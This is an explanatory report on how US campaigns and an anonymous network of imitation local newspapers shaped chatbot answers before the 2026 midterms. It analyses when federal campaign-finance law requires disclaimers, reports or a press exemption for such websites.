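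The Sentinel mailers are probably the closest precedent for a chatbot's citation, since they also cited an imitation newspaper as a source. But people who ask a chatbot a question have less reason to expect an attempt to persuade them than people who receive a political mailer, who generally know that someone wants their vote.

### Open answer engine optimisation in 2026

Campaigns can also try to influence chatbots without disguising anything. About six months before the election, operatives in both parties told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that they had barely started. A spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, warned that any campaign ignoring chatbots risked falling behind. American Bridge was further along. In 2025 it began publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily search.

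The usual advice was to state a candidate's background and positions directly on the campaign website and repeat them on other platforms. Operatives believed that Google's Gemini relied heavily on YouTube and Grok on the social network X. In Campaigns and Elections' *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, Gehrke of the Democratic firm GPS Impact also suggests technical steps such as simple web pages, dated updates with bylines and clear answers to policy questions, and tells campaigns to stop blocking AI crawlers. The operator of the imitation news network used similar methods.

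The advice may not work reliably. Gehrke's firm scored campaign websites on how well they suited AI search, and in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey it gave the site of the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, 74 points and that of the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, 66. But when the firm asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do on healthcare, the answer cited none of his pages and drew instead on other organisations, including two that had endorsed Sherrill. Sherrill controlled about half the sources in her Google AI profile, helped by an official congressional website and a well-organised YouTube presence. Gehrke attributes Ciattarelli's result to missing technical cues on his website. That may be right, but the site still scored higher than Sherrill's.

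NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that the Democratic-aligned public relations firm Orchestra commissioned from Evertune, an AI marketing company. The study found that in Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited the issue pages of Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, which the researchers found detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, however, chatbots explained the Republican message more coherently, perhaps because Republicans had repeated one argument more consistently. The chatbots would not endorse anyone or predict a winner.

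The study also estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. NOTUS did not report how Evertune reached the figure, and both companies stand to gain if campaigns think chatbots are important. Even if the estimate is accurate, the number is small compared with political advertising. At that rate, chatbots would receive about 25 million political questions from all their users in 38 weeks. Over roughly the same period, the Sentinel's advertisements appeared 108 million times in Michigan alone. People probably ask more political questions before an election, and they may pay more attention to an answer they asked for than to a Facebook advertisement. But most political questions have nothing to do with a particular House race.

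Several tools now let campaigns check how chatbots answer voters' questions. The chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, which stores answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about candidates in each state and shows the sources for those answers. The progressive group Run for Something launched CampSight, which asks chatbots questions through an ordinary browser and can simulate different kinds of voter, such as a single mother concerned about childcare. A Missouri candidate said in a NOTUS report carried by Stocktonia that CampSight had suggested clearer wording for policy pages and extra code to help chatbots find them.

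Run for Something's case study of Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California found that chatbots ranked Steyer sixth on issues such as the cost of living. The study presents this as one reason Steyer finished third in the primary despite more than $200 million in spending. But the ranking could just as well have reflected the campaign's existing weaknesses, and Run for Something was promoting a product that tracks such rankings.

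Its more helpful finding is that chatbots often omitted paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI firms, according to co-founder Amanda Litman. Some publishers also block AI crawlers. When newspapers are absent from the results, campaign pages and imitation newspapers have less competition. There can be good reasons to fill the gap. Litman said that for a time, chatbots asked about Mississippi's Senate race left out the Democrat because too little well-structured information was available.

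NOTUS looked for a similar tool from a right-leaning organisation but found none. Neither the Republican National Committee nor the NRCC would say whether it helped campaigns track chatbots. Most public evidence of this work therefore comes from Democrats, but Republican campaigns may be doing it privately or through commercial marketing firms.

### Where does optimisation become deception?

Bot Mutiny reported that Renée DiResta objected to posing as a news outlet and that Patrick Warren said disguised advertising is old. The history since 2014 supports Warren's point, but the two views are compatible because an old practice can still mislead people.

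DiResta criticizes both a false appearance and a lack of disclosure, which can occur separately. The NRCC disclosed its role in 2014, but Cavender still objected to how the sites looked. An anonymous leaflet conceals its author without having a false appearance.

A candidate's own question-and-answer page has neither problem. Ossoff's issue pages are one-sided, as readers expect of a campaign website, and anyone who follows the link can see whose they are. A campaign could still abuse the technique by publishing hundreds of nearly identical pages to crowd out other sources. That would be spam, but it wouldn't deceive voters about who was speaking. A campaign also isn't necessarily to blame if a chatbot presents its claims as fact. Gehrke's firm found AI answers in one state that used an opponent's campaign advertisement as a factual source on economic policy.

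An openly partisan site with no named owner is harder to judge. The network's ten opinion sites, which urged people to vote for particular candidates, are close to this. Anonymous political argument has a respectable history in the United States, where Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist essays under the name "Publius". Readers can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but they cannot take the writer's interests into account.

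A single anonymous site of this kind hides who runs it but doesn't necessarily create a false belief. When one operator runs several sites that cite one another, they falsely appear to be independent. A chatbot that retrieves three of them could treat them as separate sources and present their agreement as support. DiResta's suggested notice that the sites are linked would address this problem.

The one-candidate "newspaper" is the clearest case. Scarpinato's argument that voters can recognise a political website could also be used to defend the Beacon, and Smith's joke about its narrow idea of local news suggests that a visitor who looked around would recognise it as political. But a chatbot user may see only the newspaper's name beside a link. NewsGuard similarly complains that chatbots often put unreliable publishers next to credible ones without helping users tell them apart.

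Scarpinato's argument also cannot excuse the "news articles" label in the Beacon's source code, because voters would not normally see it. On its own, the label could reasonably be defended on the grounds that website owners use such labels loosely, but the site's name and self-description gave the same false impression.

Some partisan outlets fall between real local newspapers and imitations. An editor at the American Independent defended its work with Local Report as a way to supply fact-based local news where newspapers had closed. Axios's account raises doubts about how well the sites did this, but they did publish local items and name their writers. A newspaper that covers its town isn't an imitation merely because it is partisan. That defence weakens as an outlet covers less besides its preferred candidates and hides more about its backers.

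Ossoff's pages suggest that chatbots will cite openly political material if it is detailed and easy to use, so the Beacon might have been cited as often if its operator had presented it as the work of McCann's supporters. Nobody has published a test of whether the same articles attract more citations under a newspaper's name. If they do not, the disguise did not help the site get cited, and its only use was to make voters trust the source more.

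## When does federal law require a political website to say who paid for it?

Federal law required the Kalamazoo Beacon to name its backer if a political committee ran the site, but probably not if anyone else did. The legal term for this notice is "disclaimer." The requirement comes from *Publication and distribution of statements and solicitations*, section 30120 of title 52 of the United States Code, and from the regulations of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers and enforces federal campaign finance law in civil cases.

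Whether these rules apply depends on who is speaking, how the message reaches the public and, in some cases, whether it urges people to vote a certain way. They apply in the same way whether or not the website pretends to be a newspaper. The rules cover elections for president, the Senate and the House, so state law mostly governs a site promoting a city council candidate or a state judge.

### Websites run by political committees

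The Code of Federal Regulations section *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* requires political committees to put a disclaimer on every website they make available to the general public. These committees include candidates' campaigns, national party committees and super PACs. According to Federal Election Commission guidance, the requirement applies whether or not the site urges a vote or asks for money. A committee therefore could not avoid the disclaimer by publishing only news-style articles about policy.

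The disclaimer's wording depends on who paid for the message and who approved it. For a campaign, the Federal Election Commission's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives the example "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." A super PAC acting on its own must give its full name and one contact detail (a street address, telephone number or website address), and state that no candidate authorised the message.

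The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", and it fails that standard if readers can easily overlook it. More detailed rules on type size and colour contrast apply to paid internet advertising but not to a committee's own website. It is therefore debatable whether sites like those of the National Republican Congressional Committee in 2014, which named the committee in a box at the bottom of the page, met the standard.

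If a party committee or super PAC ran the 2026 network, the missing notices broke this rule. Such committees usually have lawyers who know the rule well, which is a modest reason to doubt that one was responsible. But an operator willing to invent local newspapers might also be willing to leave off a disclaimer.

### What "placed or promoted for a fee" means

The rule is much narrower for everyone else. Online, a company, nonprofit or individual needs a disclaimer only on a "public communication" that urges people to elect or defeat a candidate or asks for contributions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication* defines the term to include broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other "general public political advertising". On the internet, the term covers only messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or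 advertising platform.

The FEC reached this wording in stages. In 1995 it decided that NewtWatch, a political committee's website, was political advertising and needed a disclaimer. In 2002 Congress introduced the term "public communication" without mentioning the internet, and the FEC then excluded all online messages from its definition. It kept a separate disclaimer rule for committees' websites and bulk emails. A federal court rejected the blanket exclusion in *Shays v. FEC* (2004) because some online messages clearly were political advertising. In response, the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) extended the definition to advertising that someone had paid to place on another person's website.

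By the 2020s much of that advertising appeared in apps and on streaming services. The Federal Election Commission's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) extended the definition to cover these ads from March 2023. It also requires that readers normally be able to see an online ad's disclaimer without clicking on anything, although an advertiser may use a shorter version with a link when the full one would not fit or would take up more than a quarter of the ad's space.

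Another rule added the words "or promoted" in January 2024. Until then, an advertiser could argue that a video posted for free on a social network needed no disclaimer, even if the advertiser later paid the network to show it to more people.

The definition does not cover an unpaid page on the operator's own website. In 2006 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) reasoned that most people could reach a mass audience through television only by paying large fees, while most people who wanted to publish online could afford to. It distinguished advertisements on someone else's site from ordinary online speech because the advertiser pays to place them. In 2024 the FEC confirmed that the definition does not cover speakers who spend money only on creating a message or on publishing it through a forum they control.

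The network's operator must have paid for domain names and probably for hosting, but the definition doesn't cover the costs of running one's own websites. A fee to a consultant for answer engine optimisation would probably fall outside it too, even though the work is meant to make pages more prominent. Under the 2024 wording, promotion counts only when somebody pays the website, app or platform on which the message becomes more prominent, and a consultant who rewrites articles as questions and answers is none of these. A search advertisement bought from Google would have counted, because the FEC has treated paid search results as advertising since 2006.

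In 2019, the FEC published a proposal that would have extended the disclosure requirement to online communications "produced for a fee", which might have covered articles that paid staff wrote for their employer's own website. The final rules did not include that provision.

They also left out people whom a campaign pays to post on their own social media accounts. The FEC reasoned that these people's followers "have sought out such communications". That reasonably describes someone who follows a celebrity or types in a blog's address. It fits the Beacon less well, since a voter who asked ChatGPT about affordability had not gone looking for the Beacon.

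Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to close the gap for these paid posts. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger disclosure, cites a 2022 video in which the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi mocked Mehmet Oz, a Senate candidate in Pennsylvania. The campaign of Oz's opponent, John Fetterman, had paid for the video, but the video did not disclose this. The proposed rule would probably do little about imitation newspapers, because it concerns influencers. The petition defines them as people with a significant number of followers on social media, and a website registered in September has no followers.

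### Does the website urge a vote?

Express advocacy is wording that clearly urges people to elect or defeat an identified candidate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and Definitions* contains two tests for it, and a message needs to meet only one.

Under the narrower test, the message must use a phrase such as "vote for" or "re-elect", or a slogan such as "Smith for Congress" that can have no other reasonable meaning in context. The broader test considers the message as a whole, with limited attention to outside events such as an approaching election. A message meets this test only if its electoral part is unmistakable and reasonable people could not disagree about whether it encourages a vote or some other kind of action.

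The network ran paired sites for ten House candidates. The opinion sites called on readers to vote for the candidates, which is express advocacy under either test. Most of the Beacon's stories would probably not count as express advocacy under either test, because a reader could reasonably take an account of a candidate's policies and record as information, though the stories may also have left readers favouring Sean McCann.

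A site would be more likely to meet the broader test if the FEC judged it as a whole. An outlet that appears seven weeks before an election and writes about only one candidate has few plausible purposes besides electing that candidate. But the definition applies to a "communication", and it is unclear whether that means one article or an entire website.

CyberScoop found the sentence "Candidate X is the stronger choice" repeated across the network. It is harder to classify because it doesn't tell anyone to vote. But in an article that compares two candidates for voters just before an election, "choice" is hard to read as anything but a vote, and the FEC could reasonably treat the sentence as express advocacy.

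This distinction matters for financial reports, but it does not affect whether a company or an individual must put a disclaimer on an unpaid website. Neither kind of site is a public communication, so the owner could publish "Vote for Sean McCann" without saying who paid.

Television has a stricter rule. An advertisement that names a House candidate needs a disclaimer, even if it does not urge a vote, when it airs within 60 days before the general election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the district. The operator registered the network's domain names 49 days before the election, so everything the sites published about the ten candidates before the vote appeared within that period, but the television rule expressly excludes the internet.

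### When the operator must file a report

A disclaimer appears on the message itself, while a financial report goes to the FEC, which publishes it. The two requirements apply under different conditions, so an operator may have to meet one but not the other.

Spending on express advocacy is an independent expenditure if the spender does not coordinate it with a candidate or party. Independent expenditures aren't limited to public communications, so they can include the cost of an unpaid website. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?*, anyone other than a political committee must file a report after making more than $250 in independent expenditures on a given election in a calendar year. The Federal Election Commission collects these reports quarterly on Form 5.

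Until the 20th day before an election, anyone who spends a total of $10,000 or more on one race must report it within 48 hours. From then until the day before the vote, the threshold is $1,000 and the deadline is 24 hours. For the 2026 midterms, the change came after 14 October. A smaller sum spent in October need not appear until the year-end report, due on 31 January 2027, so the absence of a Form 5 for the network in early December would prove little.

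The thresholds apply to each race separately, so an operator using cheap hosting and AI-written articles could have run a news-style site and an opinion site in each of the ten districts without spending $250 on any one race.

A Form 5 can also reveal donors. The Federal Election Commission issued its *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* after a court decision in *CREW v. FEC*. Before the decision, groups generally named only donors who gave money for a particular advertisement. They must now also name those who gave more than $200 in a year to influence federal elections.

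A group becomes a political committee, with much heavier reporting duties, if it receives more than $1,000 in contributions or makes more than $1,000 in expenditures in a year. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court limited this definition to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is to nominate or elect candidates, so that organisations that mainly discuss political issues would not have to register. The FEC determines a group's major purpose case by case.

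Under this test, a nonprofit with many other activities could pay for the network's websites without becoming a political committee. A group that existed only to run them would probably be a political committee if it spent more than $1,000 on sites urging votes for House candidates. It would then need disclaimers on all its public websites, including the news-style ones. One person acting alone is not a group, so they cannot become a committee this way.

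The FEC also exempted unpaid internet activity by individuals in 2006. The exemption covers their time and their use of computers, software and domain names, even if they are working with a candidate. It does not generally cover paid advertising on other people's websites, and it probably would not cover the wages of writers hired by a volunteer.

### Coordination with a candidate

When an outsider plans spending with a candidate, the law generally treats the money as a contribution to that candidate. These contributions have dollar limits, and companies may not make them at all. Hidden cooperation between the Beacon's operator and McCann's campaign could therefore be a serious matter, depending on the kind of communication involved.

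To decide whether a message is a "coordinated communication," the Federal Election Commission looks at who paid for it, what it contained, and how the payer dealt with the candidate or party. Evidence that the candidate requested the message, or took a material part in decisions about it, can satisfy the conduct requirement. Unpaid websites usually do not meet the content requirement, which covers public communications and, when the payer is not a party committee, television and radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. A page on the operator's own site is neither, so it would not be a coordinated communication even if the campaign had helped to plan it.

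The plaintiffs in *Shays* complained about this kind of result. Under the 2002 rules, an online message could not count as coordinated, however closely its sponsor had worked with a campaign. The 2006 rule fixed this for paid advertising but not for unpaid websites.

This exemption has limits. The super PAC Correct the Record worked openly with Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and argued that its spending was exempt because it published its messages free online. In *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC*, a federal district court ruled in December 2022 that the FEC had wrongly dismissed a complaint about the spending, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The exemption could cover the cost of an unpaid post, but not spending only loosely connected to one. A separate rule treats paying to republish a campaign's own materials as a contribution by the payer, so a company that copied a candidate's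 policy pages would take a greater risk than one that wrote its own.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The FEC had not updated its guidance by August because it had too few commissioners to act. Party committees are political committees, however, so their public websites still need disclaimers.

### The same website under four operators

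Suppose an outside operator spends $5,000 in September 2026 on a site like the Beacon, which presents itself as local news and praises one House candidate. The operator spends another $5,000 on a twin site that tells readers to vote for that candidate. Nobody buys advertising for either site, the operator does not coordinate with the candidate, and the exemption for genuine news organisations does not apply.

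| Operator | Disclaimer on the sites | Report for the news-style site | Report for the site urging a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | Required on both | Regular campaign report | Regular campaign report |
| Super PAC | Required on both | Regular committee report | Regular committee report, listed as an independent expenditure |
| Company or nonprofit that is not a political committee | Not required on either | None | Form 5, because the cost exceeds $250 |
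| Unpaid volunteer using the internet exemption | Not required on either | None | None |

The campaign has to disclose the spending, but if it paid through a consultant, its report may not identify the websites. Campaign Legal Center found this problem in 2024, when the Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million in payments to Village Marketing Agency for "digital consulting". The public could not tell which influencers had received the money. A disclaimer on a campaign's own website avoids this problem by naming the payer beside the content.

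The super PAC must name the candidate it supports when it reports the cost of the second site. If it had spent the $5,000 after 14 October, it would also have had to file within 24 hours. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets that deadline for committees that spend $1,000 or more on a race in the final weeks.

The company or nonprofit must report its spending on the site that urges a vote, but it doesn't have to put its name on the site. To learn who paid, a voter would have to know that a report might exist, find it in the FEC's records and connect the payment to the website. There would be no report for the news-style site.

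The volunteer's result assumes that the $5,000 went to things the exemption covers, such as software and domain names. If it went to freelance writers instead, the second site would probably require a Form 5, but the first still would not.

Operators outside the committee system therefore have fewer duties if their sites are more misleading. If an operator removes "vote for" and writes like a local reporter, the site is harder to recognise as political and the reporting requirement no longer applies. Congress and the FEC wrote these rules to expose election spending, not to address the separate wrong of impersonating a newspaper.

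### Disclosure and the right to anonymous speech

Requiring a speaker to reveal who paid burdens speech, so the government needs a good reason for it. The Supreme Court accepted three in *Buckley*: disclosure helps voters judge candidates by showing where political money comes from, discourages corruption, and provides the records needed to enforce contribution limits.

The Court again relied on voters' interest in information in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The decision allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited amounts on independent political messages, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclaimer and reporting requirements, noting that these do not prevent anyone from speaking. They also rejected the argument that the Constitution permits disclosure rules only for express advocacy or its equivalent. Congress therefore probably has some room to require disclaimers on material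 like the Beacon's, although the case concerned television advertising shortly before an election and did not settle how far such a rule could apply to an unpaid website.

An earlier decision, *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), dealt with a problem similar to the imitation newspapers: groups were running political advertisements under names that concealed their backers. One of them, Citizens for Better Medicare, sounded like a patients' association but was a platform for drug manufacturers. The Court thought voters could hardly make informed choices when such names hid the real speakers. The same reasoning applies to a candidate's supporter who writes as the Kalamazoo Beacon.

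The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to require disclosure of who paid for political advertising, but it has not held that the Constitution obliges Congress to do so. Campaign Legal Center goes further than the Court when it describes voters as "constitutionally entitled" to this information. If the statute and regulations don't cover a website, voters generally have no constitutional right to know who operates it.

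The leading case for anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court overturned the fine, reasoning that people may have honest reasons to write anonymously, including fear of retaliation and a wish to have readers judge the argument without judging the author. The Court also thought that a name on the leaflet revealed more than a spending report would, because it tied the author directly to a particular and perhaps unpopular opinion.

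The volunteer in the four-operator example is much like McIntyre. A schoolteacher who built one website for McCann might fear trouble from an employer or neighbours, and a federal rule requiring a name and address on every such site would discourage some people from publishing. Opponents of the wider definition raised a similar worry about ordinary citizens' speech during the 2024 rulemaking. But *McIntyre* is not a complete defence, because it concerned a local tax vote, and the Court recognised that the government has stronger reasons for disclosure in elections for public office.

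The network's size weakens the comparison further. McIntyre's leaflets were not entirely candid either, because her signature suggested a group when there was mainly one person. But she did not invent dozens of publications, and a writer can stay anonymous without doing that.

Some speakers can obtain exemptions from otherwise valid disclosure rules. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982), the Supreme Court excused a small party from naming its donors because it had shown a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. This exemption protects people in real danger without giving anonymity to every well-funded group, but a frightened volunteer may not have the money or evidence to bring such a case.

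A narrower rule could require only the notice Renée DiResta suggested, which would say that the sites are linked. This would put a private individual at much less risk than publishing a name and address, but it would not show voters whether a company, a party or a neighbour had paid. The Supreme Court treated that information as valuable in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. Federal disclaimer rules have no intermediate notice of this kind, so a website's operator either must identify the payer or need not disclose anything on the site.

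## Could the websites count as news under the law?

The network's operator could claim that the websites were news outlets, which federal campaign finance law largely exempts. The claim is weak on the published facts, but it might still succeed because the FEC has accepted openly partisan outlets as news before and has shown little interest in why their founders started them.

The press exemption is in the statute's definition of an expenditure, in section 30101 of title 52. The cost of a "news story, commentary, or editorial" in a newspaper, magazine, broadcast or other periodical is not an expenditure, unless a political party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The current regulation, eCFR's *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media*, extends the exemption to websites. Exempt material needs no disclaimer, and the publisher doesn't have to report its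 cost.

The exemption would change little for a company running only the Kalamazoo Beacon, since an unpaid website that avoids express advocacy already needs neither a disclaimer nor a report. It would matter more for the ten opinion sites that urged people to vote, and most for a group that existed only to run the network. Exempt costs don't count towards the $1,000 in spending that can make such a group a political committee, so the group might avoid having to register and put disclaimers on all its sites.

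### The FEC's test

The FEC first asks whether the publisher is a "press entity", a term that neither the statute nor the regulations define. No single fact decides this, but according to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) in a case about the progressive publisher Courier Newsroom, the main question is whether the publisher is in the business of producing news, commentary or editorials "on a regular basis".

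The FEC then asks who owns or controls the publisher, and whether the activity that prompted the complaint was a "legitimate press function." To decide whether it was, the FEC considers whether the material was available to the general public and resembled what the publisher normally produces. In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court refused the exemption to a special edition of an advocacy group's newsletter. The group had used different staff and printers from usual, and had sent the edition to far more people.

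For an outlet that belongs to a party, political committee or candidate, the exemption covers only genuine news stories that form part of a pattern of "reasonably equal coverage" of the opposing candidates. The FEC's *AO 2005-07* (2005) held that genuine news stories from a media company partly owned by a federal candidate remained exempt. It also allowed the company to run the candidate's own opinion columns, provided they were not coordinated communications.

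### Why bias does not disqualify an outlet

American newspapers have long endorsed candidates, and an exemption that covered only neutral reporting would put every editorial page under the FEC's supervision. When Congress wrote the exemption in 1974, a House report said that the law should not burden the freedom of the press. The FEC therefore doesn't examine a publisher's viewpoint, and a biased article can be exempt even if it tells readers whom to vote for.

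In 2005 the FEC applied the press exemption to Fired Up!, a company with several state websites that it called "unabashedly progressive". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005) described the decision as welcome for people who wanted to publish online without fear of fines.

Melothé, a planned internet television station, was a harder case in 2008. It expected to feature and support only Democratic candidates, and asked whether it could also solicit money for them. Campaign Legal Center objected that this was a partisan campaign operation, according to Next TV's *CLC Urges FEC to Deny Internet-TV Station Exemption*. The FEC's lawyers drafted conflicting answers. *Advisory Opinion 2008-14 Draft C* (2008) would have refused the exemption, while *Advisory Opinion 2008-14 Draft B* (2008) would have granted it for most of the station's plans. The commission eventually accepted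 the programming as normal press business, but distinguished it from taking an active part in campaigning.

In 2004 the FEC refused the conservative group Citizens United the exemption for its films, partly because the group did not regularly make documentaries. By 2010 it was making them regularly, and the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2010-08* (2010) exempted both the films and the marketing for them.

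### Courier Newsroom and the Illinois newspapers

Courier Newsroom runs a national website and several state ones. In 2020 the conservative group Americans for Public Trust complained to the FEC that Courier was a Democratic political committee and that its "newspapers" were advertisements. The complaint cited a 2019 memo in which Courier's chief executive, Tara McGowan, argued that Republicans were persuading voters more effectively through online news content and proposed a news company to reverse that advantage. Courier had also paid Facebook to show articles about Democratic candidates to people in those candidates' districts.

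The commissioners voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint on 22 March 2022, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2022). They found that Courier hired experienced journalists, from outlets including The New York Times, and published many articles unrelated to elections. They saw no sign that it produced its election articles differently. Courier's majority owner, Acronym, was a nonprofit that worked to elect progressives, but the complaint had not shown that Acronym was itself a political committee.

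Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022) reports that Courier called the complaint frivolous, while its opponents still described the company as a "dark money group masquerading as a news outlet". The FEC said in a footnote that it could choose to examine an organisation's electoral purpose in future cases.

An earlier case from Illinois is closer to the 2026 network because nobody could be sure who controlled the newspapers. In August 2016 the DuPage Policy Journal ran two articles about Tonia Khouri, a Republican candidate for the House, that relied largely on quotations from her Facebook page. The paper's publisher, Local Government Information Services, was partly owned by Dan Proft, the treasurer of a super PAC, Liberty Principles. Some of the publisher's newspapers had earlier stated on their websites that the PAC was paying for the print editions.

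The publisher replied that it put out hundreds and sometimes thousands of local stories a week, including sports and community events. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2019) reached no conclusion on the press exemption because the ownership records were incomplete. The FEC dismissed the claim of coordination with Khouri for lack of evidence, and decided that the two articles cost too little to justify more work on the other claims.

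According to the FEC's *MUR #7148 Liberty Principles PAC, Inc., et al*, the commissioners split two to two on whether there was reason to believe that the PAC and the two companies behind the newspapers had broken the disclaimer rules. A vote in favour would also have authorised the FEC's lawyers to demand documents and testimony. The FEC's *Certification for MUR 7148* (2019) names Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, both Republicans, as the two who voted against.

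Napoli (2025) argues in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations* that this outcome taught political operators to make ownership as confusing as possible. The FEC can force a company to disclose its financial records, but a person who files a complaint generally can't. Napoli also cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation that found Republican campaigns in Illinois had used a private online portal to request stories from the same publisher's sites.

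No known FEC complaint names Metric Media. The Illinois case comes closest because Brian Timpone, who founded the company that supplied articles to the newspapers, is also a central figure in Metric Media.

### The Morning Mirror

Star Spangled Media, the company behind the Main Street Sentinel, launched another website called the Morning Mirror in spring 2024. That May it asked a state agency, Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission, to rule that the site was press. An Arizona law requires some groups that spend money on campaign messages to reveal their donors, and the company wanted to know whether its articles, and the advertisements it bought to promote them, would count as such spending. Arizona's exemption for news is almost the same as the federal one, so the agency used the FEC's test.

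Star Spangled Media's *Advisory Opinion Request* (2024) makes about as good a case as a site of this kind can. The company said that it leaned left but endorsed nobody, that it also covered sport, pop culture and weather, and that no party or political committee owned it. Its lawyers, who included Courier's lawyer Jonathan Berkon, pointed out that the FEC had never required a new publisher to show a track record. They also argued that an advertisement for an exempt article is itself exempt.

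The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2024-05* (2024), issued on 27 June, accepted that the Morning Mirror was a press entity because it had published some non-political news. It also accepted the company's word that no party, committee or candidate controlled it.

The agency had difficulty with the last step. The site had about nine general stories and a little over 40 local items, mostly flattering profiles of politicians that drew on the politicians' own websites. It listed no staff or address, and its articles had no bylines. The agency could not tell whether the company produced the profiles in the same way as its other articles, so it declined to say whether the exemption applied and asked for more facts. The chair signed the published opinion, which gives no vote count.

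Two months later, CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) said Arizona had "rebuffed" the company, which is slightly too strong. But the article showed why the agency had been right to want more information. The Morning Mirror had bought advertisements about candidates in 34 state legislative districts, and 29 of those districts were on a short list of targets that the Democratic super PAC Forward Majority had published. Image files for 22 advertisements had names beginning "FwdMaj".

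CJR also compared 53 draft advertisements with the articles they promoted and found that the advertising agency had posted 46 of the drafts before the articles appeared. A newspaper normally writes a story before advertising it. When the advertisement comes first, the story may exist mainly to make the advertisement look like news. CJR acknowledged that none of this disproved the company's statement about its ownership.

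### Applying the test to the Kalamazoo Beacon

The Beacon's operator could first cite precedents that a publisher needs no track record and, under Melothé, may cover only politics and support only one party. The Beacon's sixteen stories between mid-September and the end of October average two or three a week, as many as some small local newsletters publish. Most of the network's sites linked to source material, and nobody has reported false statements in them. Arizona also accepted the Morning Mirror as a press entity based on a handful of general stories.

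All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about Sean McCann, so it had none of the articles unrelated to elections that helped both Courier and the Morning Mirror. Regular publication is also hard to show for a site that appeared seven weeks before a vote, particularly as VisionHeight found that the network published its articles in large batches. In the 1980s the FEC refused the exemption to a California pamphlet called "Republican Spoken Here", which it described as simply a communication about electing more Republicans. The Beacon could be described in much the same way, but for a different party.

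The ownership step can't be completed without knowing the operator. If it was a party committee, a super PAC or McCann's campaign, the Beacon would have needed to give McCann's opponent reasonably equal coverage, and it plainly did not. The FEC's lawyers similarly thought that a website connected with Joe Miller, a Senate candidate in Alaska, was a press entity but not exempt, because it carried so many articles in his favour. The commissioners still dropped that case 4–0, using their discretion over which cases to pursue, according to the FEC's *MUR #7163 Citizens for Joe Miller*.

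An unaffiliated company or nonprofit would pass the ownership step, but it would have to identify itself to claim the exemption, as Courier and Star Spangled Media did. An operator that wants to stay anonymous may never need the exemption if nobody can identify it well enough to bring a case.

The last step works badly for a site like the Beacon because it was designed to catch established publications that depart from their routine, such as the newsletter with the special election edition. The Beacon only ever promoted McCann, so it never departed from its routine. A literal reading would favour a site that had never published ordinary news over one that had published a little. The FEC could avoid that result by relying on its principle that the exemption protects press activity and not campaigning, or by treating all 37 websites as one publisher. The second approach would make the output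 look more regular, but it would also group the Beacon's articles with opinion pieces urging people to vote for the same candidate.

The Beacon probably isn't exempt. Courier had reporters and covered a range of subjects, and even Melothé was a named company that had explained its plans to the FEC. The Beacon covered one subject, and nobody was willing to take responsibility for it. But a complaint would more likely end without a decision on the exemption, as the Illinois one did, and the FEC would first need enough commissioners to vote.

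### Should regulators decide who is a journalist?

Some commissioners think the FEC should stop asking who counts as the press. Cooksey agreed with the dismissal of the Courier complaint but, in *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, called the "press entity" step unworkable and unconstitutional. He argued that the First Amendment protects everyone who publishes, even occasionally. He cited *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court criticised laws that treat media companies differently from other companies. Chief Justice Warren Burger had earlier compared separating the "institutional press" from everyone else to the licensing of printers in Tudor and Stuart England.

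Cooksey would keep only the questions about ownership and press function, and would define press function broadly enough to include the cost of writing and distributing almost any news or commentary. The Beacon would then pass unless a party, political committee or candidate controlled it. Officials would not have to judge anyone's journalism, but the outcome would depend on ownership, which imitation newspapers are especially good at hiding.

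Napoli wants the FEC to investigate more thoroughly. In the Courier case, the FEC relied heavily on the content of the company's websites, and AI can now fill a website with plausible local stories for very little money. The existing test gives operators a reason to do this. ChatGPT cited the Beacon even though the site had no articles about school sports or road repairs, but a few dozen of them would have improved its legal position.

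Napoli suggests that a press entity should devote at least half its budget or staff to "actual journalism". The Beacon's operator may have spent almost everything on articles, so someone would still have to decide whether those articles were journalism. Napoli also proposes studying when a site publishes, though only for outlets that a party, committee or candidate controls. That test is more useful here. Royal and Napoli found that Metric Media's sites in states with disputed 2020 results suddenly ran many more human-written stories, and that this output fell by 64 to 95 percent once Congress had certified the election. A site that stopped publishing after election day would look much less like a newspaper. But that evidence would come only after people had voted, and a real local start-up might also stop publishing in November because it had run out of money.

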